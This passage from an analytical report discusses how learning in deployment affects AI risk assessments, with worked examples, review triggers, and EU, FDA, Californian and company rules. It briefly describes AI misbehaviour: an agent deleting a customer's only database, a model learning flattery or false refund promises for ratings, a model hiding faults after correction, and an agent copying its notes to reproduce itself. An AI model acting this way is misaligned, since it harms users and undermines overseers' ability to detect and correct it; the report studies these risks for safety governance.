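Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems, in which steady improvement always leads to the best solution. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but has no proof. He also assumes a reward that measures what people want, so the argument would not have helped with Composer's needless questions until Cursor changed the reward.

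### The rude agent and the deleted database

Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent on simulated customers who are calm and want quick answers. The agent learns to end conversations as fast as it can. After release, it deals with people who have waited weeks for a refund, and they find it rude and give it low ratings.

Suppose the model at first answers such customers rudely 90% of the time, and that a rude answer gets a reward of −1 and a polite one +1. If one weight controls the choice and the trainer takes steps of size 1, the rate of rude answers falls below 5% after 19 updates, or about four days at Composer's pace. Reaching 1% takes about 60 updates, because the trainer has fewer rude answers to learn from as the rate falls. The company may lose some goodwill, but it can apologise and pay the refunds.

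This case supports Byrnes's claim, as long as the customers' ratings reflect the rudeness. In the discussion of *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he likewise called the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, a minor training problem that ordinary feedback could correct.

Suppose a software agent learns in a sandbox to free disk space by deleting old databases. Every database there has a second copy, so the deletions do no harm. After release, the agent deletes a customer's only copy of a database. The next update may make the agent more careful with other customers' data, but it won't recover what this customer lost.

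Both agents learned a goal that fitted only their training tasks, and the same algorithm updates both. Feedback works for the agent that wrote a rude reply but not for the one that made the deletion, because the deletion caused a much larger and permanent loss. The size of that loss depends partly on things outside the model, since a nightly backup would have made the deletion a minor mistake. A developer who relies on continuous learning therefore has less need to predict every rude reply, but still needs safeguards against irreversible actions.

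Even small, reversible decisions can add up to serious harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still make things much worse if people didn't understand the steps, because nobody would know which ones to penalise.

### What learning in deployment could improve

A frozen model keeps its faults until the next release. Developers often try to suppress a fault before then by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that quickly retraining the agent could be more robust. This benefit applies whether the agent learns through weight updates or written notes. The most serious objection is that a correction may not change the goal behind the fault. Hubinger and colleagues warn that updating a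 model after it misbehaves might instead improve its planning until it no longer makes detectable mistakes.

Live use also provides feedback from conditions that developers did not anticipate, such as the angry customers in the first case. Weight updates can use this feedback too, and may even use it better, because an update can draw on far more interactions than an agent could read about before starting a task. But customers' ratings can still be misleading, for example if an agent earns a high rating by promising a refund that the company will never pay.

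Other benefits depend on memories that people can read. A supervisor could read an agent's notes alongside its written reasoning about the current task, which would make the agent's decisions easier to check. Byrnes raises the difficulty of such checks as a problem for using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Suppose an agent has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A supervisor that checks one decision in 1,000 lacks the knowledge behind that decision, so checking it could take almost as much work as repeating the whole project.

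The strongest objection to relying on notes is that they may not reveal how the agent will behave, as experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also points out that if everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent could reproduce itself by copying them to a new agent, without having to steal weights.

A lasting record could also help an agent explain its past actions. Some developers train models to confess to misbehaviour, but a model's earlier reasoning may no longer be in its context when someone asks about it. Stored memories of particular events would preserve that reasoning, but online reinforcement learning would not, because it makes actions more or less likely without recording why the model took them. Even a complete record improves the explanation only if the agent is honest, and a dishonest agent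 could use it to keep its story consistent.

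## Why a change of training method should reopen a risk assessment

Learning in deployment may make a model safer or more dangerous, and an assessment of the frozen model usually cannot show which. The case for a new assessment does not depend on expecting the worse result:

1. A risk assessment draws its conclusion from evidence and premises.
2. Some changes to a system make a premise false, or leave nobody knowing whether it is true.
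3. The conclusion is then unsupported until someone restores the premise or replaces it.
4. If the possible harm is serious, people should not keep relying on an unsupported conclusion.
5. Such a change therefore calls for a review, even if nobody has seen any harm.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. If the worst outcome is a rude email, a developer can reasonably wait for complaints and then correct the model. Waiting is harder to defend when harm would be severe or permanent, and an early period without serious faults is weak evidence of safety. After 30 nights of updates without a serious fault, the calculation used for the 300 harmless answers still allows a chance of up to 9.5% of one each night. That bound assumes that the chance stays the same, which a developer can't take for granted while the model keeps learning.

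### Old software on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers knew that seven variables might exceed this limit. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small enough.

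That belief was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight. The number overflowed and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason.

Nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, and the Board found that such a test would have exposed the fault. The accident shows that a good record is little help once a premise behind it has become false. How often reused parts fail is a separate question that one accident cannot answer, especially one remembered because the failure was so visible. The Board also wanted suppliers to declare the operating limits of each critical device. For a frozen language model, the equivalent declaration would be that the assessment holds only while the weights stay fixed.

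### Which changes count

Safety engineers use change-impact analysis to work out what a change could affect. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, cite the international standard IEC 61508, which requires engineers who modify safety software to determine which modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities they must repeat. At the company they studied, developers answered 12 questions before changing the code, including which tests to run again. The engineers found it harder to trace effects on requirements, documents and tests than on code.

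For a language model, the same analysis has to cover the premises of the safety argument. A change is a reason to reopen the assessment if it makes a premise that the conclusion depends on false or doubtful. Four possible changes to a frozen assistant give very different results on this test.

| Change | Premises it disturbs | Does one new assessment restore them? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model, trained the same way and frozen | The tested model is no longer the model in use | Yes, once testers have examined the larger model |
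| A new tool, such as sending email | None about training, but earlier tests did not cover the tool | Yes, if testers examine the model with the tool |
| A persistent memory | The weights are as tested, but behaviour also depends on notes, and repeating an experiment means restoring them | Only partly, because the notes keep changing |
| Online weight updates | All six, some immediately and others gradually | No, because later updates disturb them again |

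The table does not rank the changes by danger. A much larger frozen model may be able to help someone make a weapon even if a small model that learns every night cannot. But testers can examine the larger model once and rely on the result until the next release, whereas a model that keeps learning after the test needs a different kind of safety argument.

### What size and test scores can miss

A review trigger is a change or event that requires someone to redo a risk assessment. Triggers based on size are easy to check, but they can miss online learning almost completely. Suppose a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and now updates it on 20 million tokens a night. If each token takes about the same amount of computation, a year of updates adds only 0.05% to the original training. At that rate, the updates would take about 200 years to reach a limit of 10% of pretraining's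 computation, the figure in the example by Buhl and colleagues.

Small changes can also do great harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

A trigger based on test scores won't respond when a developer switches on learning, because the model has the same weights as the day before and so gets the same scores. The scores can change only later, and only if the tests cover the behaviour that has changed. Scores on a test of dangerous abilities could stay flat for months while users taught the model to flatter them. Triggers based on size and scores are still useful for detecting a more capable model, but they need to be combined with one that applies whenever a developer changes how or when the model learns.

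### Objections to reopening the assessment

Every update changes something, so requiring a review after every change would be useless. US nuclear regulation avoids this by basing review on how a change affects the safety analysis. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a plant's operator needs prior approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of a known accident, make a new type of accident possible, or depart from the method used in the safety analysis. Operators can make many lesser changes without it. The NRC, which regulates US nuclear plants, began revising the rule in 1998 partly to allow changes that increase risk only minimally. Under the same approach, most new checkpoints of a language model would not need a review, but a decision to have the model start learning from users would.

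The time that reassessment takes is a more serious objection. Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 people and estimated that engineers did about one impact analysis a week and spent 50 to 100 hours a year on them. That workload is manageable, but the analyses covered changes to code that the engineers had written and could read. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. Repeating that review for every nightly update would occupy more than 120 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers instead examined the updating process once a year, their work would average less than two hours per update.

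Old evidence also keeps some of its value. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose labelling each piece of evidence with the versions of everything that went into it. When one of those inputs changes, a program could flag the evidence that depends on it, directly or indirectly. They had not yet built or tested such a program.

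Evidence about the old version can also guide new tests. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (2022) describes a method for assessing an agent that has changed. Testers start with what was known about the agent before the change, add observations of its recent behaviour, and then ask it selected questions. This could save a lot of testing, but an office assistant's behaviour is much harder to describe than that of an agent with a short list of possible actions. Selected questions may also miss a change that nobody suspected.

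Developers could try to avoid review by calling online learning "personalisation" or "maintenance". A trigger that depends on whether the safety argument's premises still hold is harder to evade, because the model in use differs from the tested model whatever the training is called. But someone has to decide whether the trigger applies, and that person may work for the developer. The nuclear rule partly deals with this by requiring a written reason for each change made without approval, and a report to the regulator at least every two years.

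If a risk assessment does not define the system it covers, a developer can add a memory and claim that the assessed system has not changed. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether it covered only the language model or also its long-term memory and tools. They also wanted the safety case to say what observed behaviour would invalidate it, especially since developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that could undermine it.

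### Approving the process instead of every update

The best reply to the objections about frequency and cost is to assess the updating process once, set limits on what it may do, and reopen the assessment if the process crosses a limit. Lee and colleagues describe a similar pattern for showing that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. In their pattern, the developer follows a fixed procedure for changes and rollbacks, compares the new version with an earlier one, keeps safety indicators within limits declared in advance, and records who approved the release.

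The choice of comparison matters a lot. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated programs that classify patients as ill or healthy. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To pass, an update had to improve one measure without worsening the other by more than five percentage points.

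In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one of two measures by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25, and the measure that worsened alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates made both measures 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved.

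| Approval policy | Final sensitivity with steadily declining proposals | Final sensitivity with improving, then fluctuating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the original version prevented a slow decline but allowed later improvements to disappear. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems, though this was slower to approve good updates when every proposal was a large improvement. For a language model, this supports comparing each update with both a fixed reference checkpoint and later versions that passed.

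The policy failed when changes in the patients over time altered which version was better. Its average sensitivity was then 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise warns that earlier guarantees hold only if the data stay similar. This limitation is serious for a chatbot because its users and their requests change constantly, partly in response to the chatbot.

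Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A model that learns every night would go through 730 updates in two years, so it would probably need reviews more often. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes automatically re-evaluating a model when it drifts past a set limit, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. It notes that nobody has fully developed these measures.

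### An office assistant that learns every night

Suppose a company sells an office assistant to 200 firms, where 50,000 people use it to write emails, search files and book meetings. In tests before release, the frozen model refused 98% of requests for help with fraud, harassment or spying on colleagues, and it usually reported when it had failed to complete a task. The company now wants to update all the model's weights every night from that day's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and give every firm the same new checkpoint.

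| Premise | Effect of nightly learning | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the model in use | False after the first update | A release gate for every update |
| Good behaviour comes mainly from imitating human text | Less certain as ratings change the model | Direct tests of honesty and refusals |
| Reinforcement only adjusts that behaviour slightly | Unknown over many nights | A hard limit on change from a fixed reference checkpoint |
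| Developers choose the training tasks and rewards | False, because users choose requests and ratings | Checks on ratings, and no learning from risky subjects |
| Mistakes made while learning happen in a sandbox | False, because emails reach real people | A user's approval before sending, and recoverable deletions |
| Experiments can be repeated on an unchanged model | True only of saved checkpoints | Repeated trials of the whole learning process |

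The company can keep its tests of the login system and of the software that stops the assistant from opening files without permission. Test results for the original checkpoint remain useful as a baseline for later versions. The company must repeat its tests of refusals and honesty, and reset any monitor it calibrated on the old model.

In the confidentiality argument, the evidence that file permissions work is still valid, but it no longer supports the claim that one firm's secrets stay within the firm. If the assistant quotes a secret in a reply and the user rewards it, training might make the same words more likely in a reply to another firm. To prevent this, the company would have to remove confidential text before training or keep a separate adapter for each firm. Under the nuclear rule, a change that made this new type of accident possible would require approval even if the accident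 were unlikely.

For its release gate, the company should have to show, with 95% confidence, that the new version's refusal rate on dangerous requests is no more than one percentage point below the original. Running 300 requests through the old and new versions and looking for a statistically significant difference would be too weak a test, because it would detect a fall from 98% to 96% only about 42% of the time. The stricter test takes about 2,400 prompts per version, and even then, one in five updates that changed nothing would fail by chance. A program can run that many prompts overnight, and wrongly rejecting an update does little harm because customers keep the previous version.

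Repeated tests also give bad updates more chances to pass. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing and the company tests one every night, there is a 79% chance that at least one will pass within 30 nights. The fixed reference checkpoint helps because the company can test the released version against it again the next night with fresh prompts. If the company compared each update only with the previous one, the fault would become part of the baseline for later tests.

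The limit on drift will eventually stop some useful learning. When the assistant reaches it, the company can either stop updating or fully assess the current checkpoint and use it as an additional reference. Moving the limit without that assessment would bring back the slow decline in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

Switching off learning for risky subjects means discarding ratings from conversations about subjects such as medical leave, passwords or complaints against a manager, so that users can't directly reward bad advice on them. But harmful behaviour can carry over from other tasks, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, so the release gate must also test the subjects that training leaves out.

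Before launch, the company should run the whole process in a sandbox with simulated users, including some who reward flattery or false claims of success. It could then try the process at five firms before extending it to all 200. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends such a phased release because the full effects of changing a machine-learned component are hard to predict. The company should also practise rolling back to the original checkpoint.

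### Conditions that would stop the updates

The company should write its stopping conditions into the assessment before learning begins, when it has less reason to excuse a disappointing result. It would stop the nightly updates and reopen the assessment if any of the following happened:

- Updates fail the refusal test four nights in a row. If the updates were harmless, this would happen by chance only about once every two years.
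- An update exceeds the drift limit on any protected prompt, such as a request to forge an invoice.
- More than a fifth of the ratings come from kinds of work that the trials did not cover.
- One firm's confidential information appears in another firm's answers, or the assistant causes serious, irreversible harm.
- A practice rollback fails, or the company loses the checkpoints or ratings it needs to investigate a fault.
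- The company changes the reward, the learning method, the assistant's tools or the frequency of updates, whatever name it gives the change.
- Six months pass without a full review.

After a leak or serious harm, the company would restore the original checkpoint immediately. In the other cases it could keep the latest version that passed its tests, if reviewers found no reason to doubt the results. Either way, people could go on using the assistant while reviewers worked out which premise had failed and whether changing the process could make it hold again.

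## What laws and company policies count as a change

The company with the office assistant set its own conditions for a review, and few current laws would have required it to do so. Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that some AI regulation treats a model as a finished product with fixed abilities. The EU and California, for example, use the amount of computation spent on training to identify which models to regulate. If a model gains abilities from its users after release, that amount becomes a poorer guide to which models need regulating, and an audit done before release becomes less useful.

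Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, was writing about a possible future, since no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use as a brain does. His criticism applies to some rules much better than others. The EU has a provision specifically for systems that keep learning, and US medical regulators have a procedure for planned changes to AI products.

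### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider is the company that markets the system under its own name. The assessment shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

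The EU AI Act treats a system as new and requires another assessment after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report with input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, a change after release counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Nobody has to show that the change caused harm. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a change of "operating system or software architecture" as an example.

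Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE reads this exception as covering online learning from users' feedback, provided the system stays within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool that updates every night from recruiters' decisions. The tool's assessment covers these updates as long as accuracy stays above 90% and the shortlisting rates for men and women stay within five percentage points of each other. An update that leaves accuracy at 92% and the rates three points apart needs no new assessment. If the gap grows to eight points, the exception no longer applies.

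A provider probably could not qualify for the exception just by writing that its model will learn from users, because that statement determines almost nothing about the changes. If it did qualify, the Act's protection would be much weaker, and the Act does not specify how precise the description must be. CERRE points out that providers can strategically choose a broader first assessment so that fewer later changes require a new one. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

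CERRE also describes cases that the definition leaves unclear. In one, an employer regularly retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE wants the guidelines to list the kinds of changes that can alter a system's risks, and its own list includes "post-training on new human feedback".

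In another of its examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sets its alarms according to the first one's risk scores. If the first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second system may become less reliable even though it is unchanged. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. The same could happen if one company's office assistant relied on the answers of another company's learning model.

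According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers doing a new conformity assessment reuse earlier tests of anything the modification did not affect.

Article 15 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, biased outputs influence later inputs. In the recruitment example, recruiters may interview mainly the people the tool ranked highly. If the tool then learns from those interviews, the new data will reinforce its original rankings. This duty concerns the design of the learning process, so it applies even when no single update is large enough to require a new assessment.

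### Start dates and general assistants

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to delay them, partly because technical standards were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Systems already in service by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

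A company that switched on nightly learning before December 2027 might argue that every later update was part of the original design. If it switched on learning in 2028 instead, it would find it much harder to deny that the design had changed. Two companies with identical products could have different duties because one switched on learning earlier.

Many assistants built on language models may never count as high-risk. CERRE finds it unclear, for example, whether a general assistant becomes high-risk when a personnel department uses it to summarise and compare job applications. Draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026 would settle many such cases. According to Mayer Brown, a system would be high-risk under this guidance if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

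Under that guidance, the company with the office assistant could stay outside the high-risk rules by clearly excluding uses such as ranking applicants. The rule on substantial modification would then not apply to its nightly updates, however much they changed the model. CERRE notes that the rule needs an assessed baseline, which general-purpose systems usually lack.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. CERRE asks how this exemption applies when a company tests an updated model on some users of an existing product. Testing is especially hard to separate from market use for Composer, because every checkpoint used to collect training data is also the product customers use.

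### One model for its whole life

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and any later development by the same provider "forms part of the same model's lifecycle", even after release. In the Commission's view, a provider could therefore update a model every night for years and still have the same model.

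This would be a bad definition for safety testing, because the 400th version may behave very differently from the first. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission expects more thorough measures "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Starting to train on live users looks like a key decision, although the guidelines don't list which decisions count.

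One provision resembles the previous section's argument for review. A provider may try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission suggests including information about the model's training techniques. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again after "a substantial change in any of the facts" behind the decision. A provider that had relied on its model being frozen would have to report a plan to start online learning, even if the model's test scores had not changed. This duty applies only to providers that have received such a decision.

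Nightly updates can also bring a model under the rules for systemic risk. Suppose a provider trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and now spends 10²³ operations a month on updates. The total would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ after 20 months. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor their use of computation throughout a model's life, and this provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold.

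The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The one-third threshold

Other companies, such as Trajectory, often modify models they did not create. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

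Suppose the original model took 10²⁶ operations to train, and a second company spends 10²⁴ operations a month on online reinforcement learning. The company reaches the threshold after

(10²⁶ / 3) / 10²⁴ ≈ 33 months

At one update a night, that is about 1,000 updates. The threshold applies only to the second company, so the original provider could use the same amount of compute, or ten times as much, without creating a new model. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), gives the same interpretation of the guidelines.

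The calculation counts all the updates together as one modification, but the guidelines do not settle whether that is correct. If each night's update counted separately, each would use about 0.03% of the original computation, and the company would never reach the threshold. Counting them together seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by dividing its training into small pieces.

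The result also depends on whether the company can find out or estimate how much computation the original model required. If it can't, and that model poses systemic risk, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10²⁵ operations, which the company would reach in a little over three months. A company that obtained the real figure from the original provider would have about 30 more months.

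A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a model that poses systemic risk must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce that risk. For less powerful models, it mainly has to document the modification and the new training data. The Commission describes the threshold as high in its *General FAQ* and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

A little training can still do a lot of damage, as Alssum and colleagues found with refusals. The Commission calls its one-third threshold indicative, so it could decide that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But a company that relied only on the threshold would have no reason to look for such a change.

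When a customer's feedback changes a model on someone else's servers, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that view, programmers who press Tab are not modifying Cursor's model in the legal sense, because Cursor decides which updates to make.

### A justification that no longer holds

Providers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with these duties. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security writes a model report explaining why the systemic risk is acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification.

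The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. For a company's most capable models, an update is also due at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a deliberate change makes an update necessary, the company has to finish the update before offering the changed model to customers.

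This rule fits learning in deployment better than any other rule for general-purpose models, because it concerns the reasons for thinking a model is safe. If a report relied on tests of one frozen checkpoint, a decision to train that model on live users would very probably undermine the report's case for safety. The company would then need a new justification before the first update. If the new report covered the updating process and set limits on it, later updates within those limits would not each need another report.

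But the company judges for itself whether its justification still holds. If it tests only for dangerous abilities, it may not notice that the model has become more flattering. The six-month rule would require an update after about 180 nights of learning.

### Medical devices that learn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for approving an AI product's future changes. When a manufacturer first applies to sell a medical device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make later. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

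FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes it as especially useful for devices designed to evolve. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update.

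Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest scans. Its authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain it every three months on images from new scanners. Each new version must find at least 92% of tumours and correctly clear at least 88% of healthy patients, in a test on scans kept out of training. A version that meets both thresholds can go to hospitals without a new application; otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. If the manufacturer wants the program to predict how long patients will live, it has to apply again, because the plan does not cover that use.

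The FDA's approach is close to approving an updating process instead of each update, which a language-model developer might also do. It is stricter than the EU's exception in that the FDA examines the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act.

The comparison with general-purpose models fails mainly because a device has a narrow purpose. Doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had a tumour, so the manufacturer can count the program's mistakes. An office assistant writes emails, gives advice and searches files, and no single measure shows whether it has become less honest. It may also learn something that nobody thought to test for.

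A manufacturer can also state the purpose of retraining in advance, which in the example is to read images from new scanners. The company with the office assistant can describe how it will collect ratings and calculate an update, but its users largely determine what the model learns. Some of them may be trying to weaken its safeguards, a risk that tumours do not pose to the imaging software.

An FDA-style plan would therefore work best for a narrow product such as Tab. Cursor could specify that the model may learn when to suggest an edit and nothing else, and could measure accepted suggestions and security flaws. For a general assistant, a regulator could approve limits on drift, tests each update must pass before release, and a procedure for rolling updates back. The regulator would still have less reason for confidence than the FDA, because the tests would cover a much smaller share of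 what the product does.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer who trained a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 10²⁴ a month on live updates would come under the law after about a month.

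A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is big enough to need a report.

This leaves much of the decision to the developer. The developer could compare each night's model with the previous night's and find no substantial modification for years. Comparing it with the version in the last report would give a different answer, as it did in Feng and colleagues' simulations of medical software. But the law requires the developer to publish its method, so outsiders could see which comparison it chose and object.

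New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach closely but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It is too early to know how regulators in either state will treat a model that changes every night.

### What the companies have promised

AI companies also have their own policies on when to reassess a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, found that the policies it compared typically require evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The event that prompts an evaluation varies between companies and has changed over time.

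According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework required tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective training computation doubled. Effective computation also counts improvements in algorithms, so a more efficient training method can bring the next test forward. Nightly updates to a deployed model, however, would each add very little effective computation.

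The April 2025 version had a more suitable trigger. It covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, if earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied as a result. One example was letting customers fine-tune the model. Switching on online learning would be similar, although the framework did not mention it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published at the same time, applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to models covered by the California and EU rules.

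OpenAI returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case for training would suit a model that learns in deployment better than a safety case for one checkpoint, because each nightly update is more training. The case would have to cover what users reward as well as what happens inside the company.

Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy required a full assessment when effective computation had grown fourfold in a relevant area, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under the second condition, a model that learned nightly would have needed an assessment after about 180 updates, even if they used very little computation. The new policy relies more on regular reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. These reports have the same advantage as the six-month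 condition, because they are due whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for another risk assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's commitment that governance bodies will review the response plan "when alert thresholds are reached" for dangerous abilities.

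None of these versions required a review because of a new training method alone. Capability was the most common trigger. That is reasonable for risks such as help with biological weapons, where a model has to be able to do harm before its willingness matters. It works less well for online reinforcement learning, which can change what a model tends to do without making it more capable. OpenAI's condition about reports that no longer apply comes closest to covering such changes, but someone at the company has to notice that a report is out of date.

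### Who is responsible for what users teach a model

Wilf-Townsend also asks who should be liable when a model's learning causes harm. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent, after using it for some time, unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but knows much less about AI than the developer, and the software company chose to bring the model into a business with particular risks.

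The AI Act partly answers this for high-risk systems by treating whoever makes a substantial modification as the provider of the modified system. This makes sense when a company deliberately retrains a model, but it would be harsh on the insurance agent, who only used the product. It also might not prevent much harm, since the agent could not test the model properly even if legally required to.

Wilf-Townsend thinks the problem extends to laws that regulate AI companies instead of individual models. These laws govern how a company develops its models, so they become less effective if the important changes happen later and elsewhere. This is a serious objection if each user has a separate model that learns on the user's own computer. It is much weaker for Composer and Tab, because a law about Cursor's conduct could cover the whole updating process.

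He expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspections of individual users' models, or rules on how developers let models change. He acknowledges that monitoring each user's model could expose private conversations. Rules on the updating process would intrude less on users and would place the duty on developers, who are best able to meet it. They would also resemble the FDA's plans, though with weaker tests.

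### How the rules apply to nightly updates

Unless otherwise noted, the table applies to a company that updates its own general assistant every night, in small steps and for the same purpose. The entries for company policies refer to the versions described above.

| Rule | What triggers a review | Would nightly weight updates trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | No, if the first assessment covered them; otherwise probably |
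| EU guidelines, for the original provider | No new model, but continuous assessment if the model poses systemic risk | No single update would; starting to learn probably counts as a key decision (uncertain) |
| EU guidelines, for another company that modifies the model | More than a third of the original training computation | After about 33 months in the example, if updates count together (uncertain) |
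| EU Code of Practice | Grounds to think the justification for accepting the risk is materially undermined; six months for the most capable models | Starting to learn probably would; later updates only if they cross the report's limits (uncertain) |
| FDA change control plan, for medical devices only | A significant change outside the authorised plan | No, if the plan covers them |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Depends on the developer's published method (uncertain) |
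| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Uncertain |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | New frontier models, or a change that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Starting to learn probably would (uncertain) |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Four times the effective computation, or six months of accumulated improvements | Yes, after six months |
| Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Only if the model became more capable |
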